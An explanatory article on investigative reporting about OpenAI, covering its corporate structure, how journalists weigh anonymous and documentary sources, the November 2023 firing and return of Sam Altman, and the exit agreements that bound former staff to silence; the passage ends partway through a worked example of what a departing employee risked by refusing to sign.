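# Investigative journalism on OpenAI and a few leading AI labs: what it found, what it missed and what it changed

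## What is investigative reporting on AI labs, and who does it?

Investigative reporting on AI labs uncovers facts that artificial-intelligence companies have not made public, such as the terms of their contracts or safety warnings from their own staff. An AI lab, or AI developer, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all AI labs, though Google and Meta also have other businesses. The leading labs are the few with the most capable models or the most users.

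Since 2023, reporters have investigated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, more closely than almost any other lab. Much of their reporting is hard to follow without some knowledge of the company's unusual legal structure.

### How OpenAI worked in 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital and capped the returns investors could earn from it. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) reports that a board of directors ran the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the for-profit business through a wholly owned management company, OpenAI GP LLC.

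OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business through a contract rather than majority ownership. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, on Columbia Law School's blog, explains that everyone who put money into the for-profit signed a partnership agreement that let the nonprofit's board govern the business and bound the business to charitable purposes. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, a figure from 2023 press reports, plus a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Microsoft invested billions on these terms. An investor of that size would normally expect a board seat, but the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that OpenAI's board did not have to give its investors any say.

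In early November 2023 that board had six members. Three were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November four did, though Altman was back within days. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) contrasts this with Meta and Google, whose founders have ultimate control over the board through a special class of voting shares.

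In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The Foundation received a 26% stake and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, can appoint and replace every director of the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, traces this right to a special share that the Foundation could keep even if it sold all its other shares.

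### Investigation and coverage

Coverage is any news item about a company, including product launches and funding rounds. An investigation is original reporting that reveals something the company had not disclosed, whatever its length or tone. Four dry paragraphs about a contract nobody outside the company had seen are an investigation, while a scathing column based on press releases is only coverage.

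In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, as a step towards selling shares to the public. AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing." The article is coverage rather than investigation, since OpenAI supplied the fact. But OpenAI did so because it expected reporters to get hold of it anyway, and a count of published investigations would miss that kind of influence.

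Heavy coverage of a company can also leave its governance unexamined. Six weeks later Bracy, a campaigner writing with Orson Aguilar, complained that there was plenty of news about the share sale but that it left out details any careful investor would want, chiefly who controls the board. Both belong to a coalition that wants regulators to pause the sale or attach conditions to it, so they have an interest in criticizing the coverage.

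Some stories are borderline cases of investigative reporting. In December 2026 The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring and reported that the Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. In October 2025 OpenAI had published a figure of about $130 billion for the equity. American charities have to show these filings to anyone who asks, so the company could not have kept the number secret for long. The story still counts as a light investigation because the Times had to get the document.

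Compilations are easy to misjudge because they often repeat earlier reporting. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture. In *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) notes that much of it had already appeared in the press, and she repeats remarks about Altman that the journalist Karen Hao had reported in The Atlantic. A reader who sees the same remark in three places may think three people have confirmed it, when all three versions come from one reporter's notes. Unless a later outlet has checked the claim independently, the only evidence for it is what the first report provided.

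### Who does the reporting

National newspapers have done a large share of this reporting. Cade Metz and Mike Isaac at The New York Times, Deepa Seetharaman and Keach Hagey at The Wall Street Journal, and Nitasha Tiku at The Washington Post all reported on OpenAI's leadership in the months around Altman's dismissal. A newspaper can put several reporters on one story and has lawyers to read it before it runs. Magazines publish less often and at greater length. Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote about OpenAI for The Atlantic, and Charles Duhigg for The New Yorker.

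Wire services sell their stories to other outlets, so an Associated Press report can appear in a Long Island newspaper. Anna Tong covered OpenAI for Reuters in 2023, and Matt O'Brien covers AI for the Associated Press. Subscription technology publications cost far more than newspapers and are written for people in the industry. The main one covering AI labs is The Information, where Jon Victor and Amir Efrati have reported on OpenAI's finances and internal disputes.

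Independent newsletters are often the work of one or two people. Eric Newcomer, a former Bloomberg reporter, writes one on start-ups and their investors, and Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, which follows AI policy. Book authors have the most time and can go back to the same witnesses over months or years. Hao's *Empire of AI* and Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, both came out in 2025. General news sites also do this reporting. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, the contracts it asked departing employees to sign.

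Some of the same reporters appear in several of these categories. Hao profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020, years before most reporters took an interest, then wrote for The Atlantic and later published her book. Hagey's book grew out of her newspaper work. Considerably fewer people therefore do original reporting on the labs than the number of publications suggests.

### Grading the evidence

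Newsrooms have written rules about which sources to trust. Reuters, in the April 2008 edition of its *Handbook of Journalism*, ranks what its own journalists have witnessed first, then named sources, and puts unnamed sources last. Reporters are almost never in the room when an AI lab makes a decision, so for this subject documents take the place of the eyewitness. That gives a scale of four grades:

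1. leaked or court documents
2. named witnesses
3. several anonymous sources
4. one anonymous source

**Documents** rank highest because their wording was fixed at the time and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Among court records, sworn testimony is stronger than a complaint, because lying under oath is punishable and the other side can challenge the testimony, while a complaint contains only one party's allegations. The weight of a leaked document depends partly on how the reporter got it, which AP requires its staff to explain as far as they can (*When is it OK to use anonymous sources?*), and partly on whether readers can see it. In its report on the 2023 dismissal, Fortune (2023) described OpenAI's structure from a corporate chart it had "reviewed", which means that a journalist saw the chart and readers have to trust the description.

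A document proves that somebody wrote certain words, but not necessarily that they are true. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's removal, the board stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The announcement is conclusive evidence that the board made this accusation, but very weak evidence that it was right, since the directors gave no examples. Exact wording can also correct a looser account. Fortune wrote that nobody on the board could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but the company announced only that the *independent* directors held no equity, which is the safer claim to repeat.

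**Named witnesses** come next. Reuters concedes that a named source may be no more reliable than an unnamed one, but naming the source lets readers judge how close the person was to events and gives the news agency some protection if anyone challenges the story. Other reporters can also question the same person again. The witness's motives still matter. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike both left OpenAI and criticised it, and both went to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which Amodei runs. They may well be right, but their accounts are stronger when a document supports them.

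**Several anonymous sources** is the grade of evidence behind much reporting about companies. Reuters normally wants two or three such sources for a story, and AP routinely asks for more than one independent source. Two people who heard about a meeting from the same colleague are effectively one source, unlike two people who attended it. In a dispute, Reuters also wants at least one source from each side, because many people on one side can share the same mistake. Large newsrooms do sometimes get anonymous sourcing wrong. In July 2015 The New York Times cited unnamed sources for a report that the US Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, and then had to retreat from the claim. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, describes the stricter rules the paper later adopted, which require an editor to know who an anonymous source is before publication.

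**One anonymous source** is the weakest grade of sourcing, and many editors will not publish on it. Reuters makes exceptions only with a supervisor's approval, and only for someone who took part in the events or who speaks officially for a party to them. In November 2023 Fortune quoted a single unnamed OpenAI investor, who said that investors had not heard about the dismissal beforehand. One investor cannot know what all the others heard, but the claim fits OpenAI's documented structure, which gave investors no say in the decision. That makes it more believable than its sourcing alone would.

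These grades apply to facts. Reuters and AP both bar unnamed sources from offering opinion, and Reuters also bars them from attacking a person, with a narrow exception for senior officials stating policy. Some outlets are less strict. If an unnamed employee reports that an executive gave two colleagues contradictory instructions, other witnesses can confirm or deny it. The employee's view that the executive is untrustworthy is a judgement, and it does not become a finding because more anonymous people share it.

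### "People familiar with the matter"

When a story uses this stock phrase, the reporter knows who the sources are and has agreed not to print their names. Many readers suppose that the reporter doesn't know either, which Sullivan (2017) says is "definitely not the case" in *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage*. Some tips do come from people who won't identify themselves even to the journalist, and the Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises using these only as a starting point for finding sources the reporter can trust.

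Reporters usually need permission from a superior to grant a source anonymity. At the American public broadcaster NPR, only certain senior editors can approve it, according to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025). They ask whether the public needs the information, whether the reporter could get it elsewhere, whether the source is in a position to know, and what would happen to the source if the name became public.

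The phrase "a person familiar with the matter" doesn't show how the person learned about it. It could describe a director who voted, the lawyer who drafted the announcement or an engineer who heard about it over lunch. Good practice is to describe the source more specifically. Reuters forbids "informed sources" and "a source" without further description, and prefers something like "a lawyer close to the transaction". News Literacy Matters, a City University of New York guide, gives a September 2019 Washington Post story about a whistleblower's complaint as a good example. The reporters cited two former US officials, explained why the two would not give their names, and then got a congressman to confirm on the record that the complaint existed.

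Reporters on AI labs often cannot describe their sources that precisely. In November 2023 OpenAI had six directors and about 770 employees, so a description exact enough to reassure readers could also have revealed the source to the company. Sources risked their jobs, and the exit agreements gave former staff another reason to stay silent. Perry Bacon Jr., a political reporter, argues in WLRN's *According To Anonymous Sources* (2018) that major investigations often could not be published without unnamed sources. That is a good reason to publish such stories, but a vague description of a source should still lower a reader's confidence, even when the reporter had no choice.

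### Why a refusal to comment proves nothing

Reporters owe the people and companies they write about a chance to answer, so most investigations include a line such as "OpenAI declined to comment". Companies stay silent for many reasons that apply equally to true and false stories, so declining to comment is not in itself an admission. A lawsuit may be under way, or the press office may have had only two hours' notice. US securities law also restricts what a company can tell the public while it prepares to sell shares, as OpenAI has been doing since June 2026.

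The wording can also hide who refused to comment and who didn't reply. In 2023 Fortune reported in a single sentence that Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, and four investment firms had "declined to comment or didn't respond". A company reported as declining to comment may even have talked at length, and its official may be the story's anonymous source. If an official says one thing on the record and contradicts it in an unattributed briefing, Reuters tells its journalists not to print both versions, and to write that the company "declined comment".

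A specific denial is more useful than silence because it commits the company to a version of events that a document or witness may later contradict. A company commits itself to very little when it calls an article "misleading" without saying which facts are wrong.

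## What did reporters establish about the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023?

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman because a majority of its members had stopped trusting what he told them. Reporters needed about sixteen months to document the reasons in detail. In the first week they published several competing explanations, most of them from anonymous sources. Reporters can now check many of those stories against sworn testimony from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and now runs a competing AI business. The case was at trial in May 2026.

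### Five days in November

In December 2023 the New York Times published the fullest early chronology of the firing, based on interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried it as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. On 16 November four directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted on a 15-minute video call to remove Altman. They told him around noon the next day, while he was in Las Vegas for a motor race. He promised to support an interim chief executive but changed his mind within hours. Greg Brockman, who had lost his post as chairman, resigned.

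That afternoon about 15 executives demanded an explanation. The directors said that Altman had lied to the board and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, objected that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The Times attributed this account to two people with knowledge of the meeting. Sutskever confirmed it under oath in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, and recalled Toner being even more direct.

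By Saturday 18 November D'Angelo and McCauley were phoning Altman to ask him to help stabilise the company. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had sided with Altman. So had Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive the day before. On Sunday the two sides failed to agree on new directors, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video service Twitch, to replace Murati. Just before midnight Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

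On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too. He said at the trial that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The parties settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

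Sutskever's deposition describes an episode missing from the Times chronology. He testified that the directors discussed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that they held a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. He opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive of it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and his recollection is the only source for the directors' attitudes.

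### The first week's explanations

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published an early explanation in *The Atlantic* on 19 November, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao summarised it a few days later in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). They reported that ChatGPT's success had driven two camps inside the company further apart. One wanted to launch more products while OpenAI was the hottest start-up in Silicon Valley. The other feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, saw people misusing ChatGPT and wanted to slow down. Altman and Brockman belonged to the commercial camp, while Sutskever increasingly sided with those who wanted to slow down.

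Hao did not claim that this was the reason for the firing, though readers could easily take it that way. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*) thought the article strongly supported that theory. When Hendrix asked Hao on 22 November whether the exact reason was still unknown, she answered that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". She couldn't tell who was behind the leaks to the press, or whether Sutskever had led the move or only delivered the message. Her sources could describe the divisions among the staff at first hand, but only four people had voted on the firing.

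Some evidence contradicted the theory from the start. Fortune (2023) reported that the day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Lightcap was not on the board, so his memo is weak evidence of the directors' motives. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told the Times that some directors did worry that ChatGPT's success was at odds with building AI safely.

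Just after Altman's return, Reuters published a more dramatic story, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two unnamed people said several researchers had sent the directors a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The two sources connected the discovery with Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils. Some staff thought Q* might be a step towards artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

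Reuters said that its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and that the researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not reply. Its sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances. OpenAI declined to comment. One source said Murati had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff, but a company spokesperson said she had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

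Other outlets soon contradicted the central claim. The Verge quoted a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported the same after several days of talking to sources close to OpenAI and its board. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) went further, citing two people familiar with the board's thinking who said it wasn't clear that anyone had ever written a letter. These sources are anonymous too, and the same person may have spoken to more than one outlet, but people close to the board are in a good position to know what it received. None of these reports denied that Q* existed.

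The story became less accurate as it was retold. IBTimes UK wrote that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity, a claim Reuters had never made. A different letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, appeared briefly on the code-sharing site GitHub and accused Altman and Brockman of deceit, and Musk posted a link to it. Platformer's sources said the board never received that letter either.

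The reporting on Altman's quarrel with Helen Toner over her paper has held up much better. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors at Georgetown published "Decoding Intentions", which praised Anthropic for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had recently begun investigating OpenAI's data collection, and Altman phoned Toner to complain that the paper could cause problems. She offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about the damage.

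According to people with knowledge of the conversations, Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she called that "absolutely false". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

Sutskever, who was also a director, confirmed part of the story under oath. He said he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had, at least at one point, supported it. He considered the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, although he could no longer recall what it criticised. He also did not remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman, so his testimony doesn't settle whether Altman misquoted McCauley.

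The Times also reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Sutskever resented Altman's promotion of another researcher to the same level as Sutskever, and that he told several directors he might quit, which they took as an ultimatum. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false".

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had agreed to. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, formed the committee that oversaw it and chose WilmerHale after interviewing several firms, according to an update OpenAI (2023) added to its announcement of Altman's return. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, which gave it far more access than any reporter had.

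OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, on 8 March 2024. OpenAI said the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

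The summary weakened the Q* story and the theory that the board had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. But it did not explain what had destroyed the trust between the board and Altman. Gerut (2024) pointed out this gap the same day in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. WilmerHale did conclude that the board's original statement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", had accurately recounted the directors' reasons. But readers still could not learn whether Altman had misled the directors, or about what.

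It is unclear from the public record whether the lawyers delivered a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) refers to a report that OpenAI did not publish, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only several briefings to the committee and a summary of findings. Taylor and Summers, the committee's two members, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he felt too far removed to judge the integrity of the investigation.

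Toner was the first named witness to give a concrete example. In a May 2024 interview, she said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched; *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) is based on that interview. In December 2023 she had spoken to The Wall Street Journal only in general terms, saying that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to make her help restore Altman (relayed by Fortune, 2023).

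### Hagey's account and Sutskever's memo

Keach Hagey supplied most of the missing detail. On 28 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an extract from her biography of Altman, for which she had conducted dozens of interviews with insiders, as Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, noted. Two summaries, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and *OpenAI #12* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, list what she reported. The main charges were these:

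- In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to the GPT-4 model. Toner later found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.
- Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, and the directors were surprised to learn it. He replied that the arrangement was temporary, that he had made it for tax reasons and that he did not benefit from it.
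- Altman told Murati that the legal department saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, to go through the safety committee. The company's top lawyer denied having said so.
- Altman promised both Sutskever and another leading researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research.
- Murati complained to directors about Altman's management. After she had raised it with him, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she agreed not to take her feedback to the board.

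Hagey also repeated the claim about McCauley and identified Sutskever as the director Altman had made it to. Several of these charges involve safety, but they are consistent with WilmerHale's finding if the directors' complaint was about honesty rather than danger. The directors could object that Altman had misreported a lawyer's advice about GPT-4 Turbo without thinking the model was unsafe. Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial supports this reading. She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune).

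Six months after the extract appeared, the lawyers in Musk's case questioned Sutskever under oath. His testimony showed that Hagey had the events right but was less reliable on his thinking. He had never spoken to her. When OpenAI's lawyer read him sentences from her article, he confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the make-up of the board would allow Altman's removal. He said he had been considering it for at least a year, and it became feasible once several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". But he denied that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

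According to the deposition, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman because the three independent directors had asked for it. The request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever sent the memo to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He believed the board should fire Altman.

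Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety committee. He also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with Lightcap, which he never checked with Lightcap. When asked why he had not talked to the people he named, he said it "didn't occur to me". He said he had not changed his view of the facts but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

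This weakens the apparent agreement between the accounts. When Hagey's article and Sutskever's memo contain the same allegation, Murati may be the source of both. Mowshowitz presumed, without inside information, that she was also a source for the article. However, Murati is a direct witness to her own dealings with Altman. In video testimony for the trial, she said that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

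Even courtroom reporting needs to be read with some care, because two outlets described Sutskever's testimony differently. Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that he had collected evidence for about a year. Bloomberg Government reported that he had been *thinking about* his concerns for that long, which is closer to his deposition.

Sutskever runs a competitor to OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, but when he testified he still had a financial stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had some reason to go easy on Altman, which makes the parts of his testimony that hurt Altman more believable.

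### Hao's book and the New Yorker investigation

Hao returned to the subject in *Empire of AI* (May 2025). She had interviewed around 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff, though the company refused to cooperate. In November 2023 she had not known whether Sutskever led the move against Altman. According to her book, both he and Murati took their doubts to the independent directors. The book appeared within weeks of Hagey's biography, and the two reporters, working separately, reached much the same account. Their agreement makes it somewhat more credible, though they may well have interviewed some of the same people.

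Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had the most documents. In posts reproduced in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they worked on their New Yorker article for a year and a half, interviewed more than 100 people, read internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of papers relating to a close colleague of Altman's. The 16,000-word article appeared in April 2026. It drew on about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos, while Sutskever had testified to 52. A separate memo he wrote about Brockman may explain the difference.

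Farrow and Marantz found no single secret in Sutskever's memos that explained the firing, although people in Silicon Valley had spent two years asking what he had seen. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described an accumulation of small episodes, and reasoned that if the memos had held a simple "smoking gun", the world would have heard about it long before. Toner's testimony a month later matched this. The first week's reporting went so badly because reporters were looking for one event to explain a decision that the directors had based on a pattern.

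Farrow and Marantz reported an older episode that resembles the dispute over McCauley. Before the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, Altman accused them of working against him and named another executive as his source. The executive came into the room and denied having said it, and Altman then denied having made the accusation, according to someone who was there. The papers the New Yorker used included Dario Amodei's own notes, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

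Altman spoke to the two reporters more than a dozen times, including for fact-checking. He attributed some of his behaviour to being a people-pleaser who avoids conflict, and said he had changed over time. He also disputed particular anecdotes. Colleagues remembered him claiming to be a champion table-tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst players in the office, but he said the claim was probably a joke. Farrow came away thinking that Altman was not a villain and often believes what he is saying at the time. If so, Altman may have believed some of the statements his colleagues called lies, though reporters can't establish from documents whether he did.

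Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating damaging rumours about Altman's private life. They found no evidence for the most serious ones, and established that rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, were pushing such claims. Their willingness to report what cleared Altman as well as what hurt him counts in favour of their method. But many of the people they interviewed gave opinions of Altman's character, and the most important charges still depend on the accounts of the few people who were present.

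### The board's silence

The directors were largely to blame for the confusion. OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said in public, and they were guarded with nearly everyone. On the day of the firing, Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said "no" and offered some generalities. Shear, the second interim chief executive, had trouble getting the detailed reasons in writing, according to a press report quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*. The board did not explain itself even to Murati, who had supplied much of its evidence and whom it was asking to run the company.

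Hagey found that the directors withheld their evidence to protect Murati, because they could hardly publish it without exposing her as its source. The plan failed when Murati and the other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit. Without examples to weigh, employees and investors had only Altman's side to go on. Platformer concluded within days that the board had doomed itself by staying silent.

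The directors moved quickly because they expected Altman to rally his allies as soon as he heard of their plan, which he did. But Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Mowshowitz, who thinks the firing was justified, concedes that the board botched it and argues that its clumsiness has distracted people from Altman's conduct. A badly run dismissal can still have good grounds, but the directors never put their evidence to Altman before they voted, which is one reason several of the charges remain disputed.

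### How the early claims stand

| Claim from November and December 2023 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The board fired Altman because it thought he was not candid | Confirmed | WilmerHale's findings; Toner's testimony |
| Altman really did mislead directors and executives | Still open | Murati testified that he did not always tell the truth; he disputes some of the charges, and many depend on second-hand accounts |
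| A dispute over safety and speed caused the firing | Contradicted as the direct cause | WilmerHale's findings; the divisions that Hao and Warzel described were real |
| A letter about Q* reached the board before the firing | Contradicted | Denials in Platformer and The Messenger; Reuters never saw the letter |
| Financial or other business wrongdoing lay behind the firing | Contradicted | Lightcap's memo; D'Angelo's answer to Nadella; WilmerHale's findings |
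| Altman discussed removing Toner after her paper | Confirmed | Sutskever's deposition |
| Altman falsely told directors that McCauley wanted Toner out | Still open | McCauley denied having said it; OpenAI says Altman remembers the conversations differently |
| Sutskever threatened to quit | Still open | Two anonymous sources against his lawyer's denial |
| Toner said that destroying the company could fit its mission | Confirmed | Sutskever's deposition |

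## How were OpenAI's exit agreements exposed, and what did they say?

The evidence about OpenAI's exit agreements comes from contracts, while many of the charges against Altman still depend on people's memories of private conversations. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox on 17 May 2024. Within six days the company had apologised, dropped the promise from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from it.

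### Equity with a condition attached

Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Employees earn it gradually, and the part they have earned is "vested". McKenzie describes a common schedule in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*: nothing for the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. People in the industry think of vested equity much like salary already in their bank account.

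Because OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, its staff received an unusual form of equity called "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of the company's future profits. Their grant agreement with a holding company set a condition on the units, which OpenAI stated in its exit letter. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

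The contract that OpenAI presented when people left, the General Release and Separation Agreement, went much further than a normal release of claims, which is a promise not to sue a former employer. A new recruit who read the grant agreement carefully could have expected only that promise and thought the condition harmless. The LessWrong forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes several of the contract's clauses from the documents that Piper published.

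In the non-disparagement clause, which had no end date, departing employees agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Unlike libel, a disparaging statement can be true, so the clause could cover accurate criticism.

Employees had already promised to protect confidential information, so the new clause mattered mainly for criticism based on public facts. A signatory who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in the comments on the LessWrong post. For example, the clause could stop a former researcher from saying that a published safety test was inadequate.

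The nondisclosure clause required departing employees to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever", so those who had promised not to criticise OpenAI could not tell anyone about the promise. Outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Insiders later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

A third clause barred departing staff from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. The LessWrong post interpreted the contract as forbidding anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and its writers conceded that he might be right. Anyone who broke the non-disparagement or confidentiality promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI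 might incur", with no upper limit.

Departing employees received nothing new in return. Companies often pay severance, which they would not otherwise owe, in exchange for a former employee's silence. OpenAI's side of the exchange, its "consideration" in contract law, was letting people keep units that had already vested.

The power to take those units away came from a longer document, the agreement that set up the holding company. Vox found that under this agreement, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The agreement also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and gave it full discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

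In a tender offer, a private company arranges buyers for its employees' shares. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock market and holders could not sell them freely, so they could usually sell only in a tender offer. By excluding someone from these offers, OpenAI could therefore prevent them from selling their units without taking the units away.

### What a leaver stood to lose

A hypothetical engineer, Ana, leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with $2 million in vested units. The company emails her the release and gives her seven days to sign it. In two real cases that Vox reviewed, the papers also expired after a week, even though the holding company's agreement allowed 60 days.

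If Ana signs, she keeps her units and can probably sell them at the next tender offer, although the company still decides who takes part. But she also agrees never to criticise OpenAI in public again, and if she lets a criticism slip in an interview ten years later, the company could sue her for damages.

To work out the cost of refusing, Ana has to guess what OpenAI would do. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it would cancel her units and a 30% chance that it would let her keep them but shut her out of every sale. Units she cannot sell are worth perhaps $500,000 to her, so exclusion would cost her $1.5 million. Her expected loss from refusing is:

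0.10 × $2,000,000 + 0.30 × $1,500,000 = $200,000 + $450,000 = $650,000

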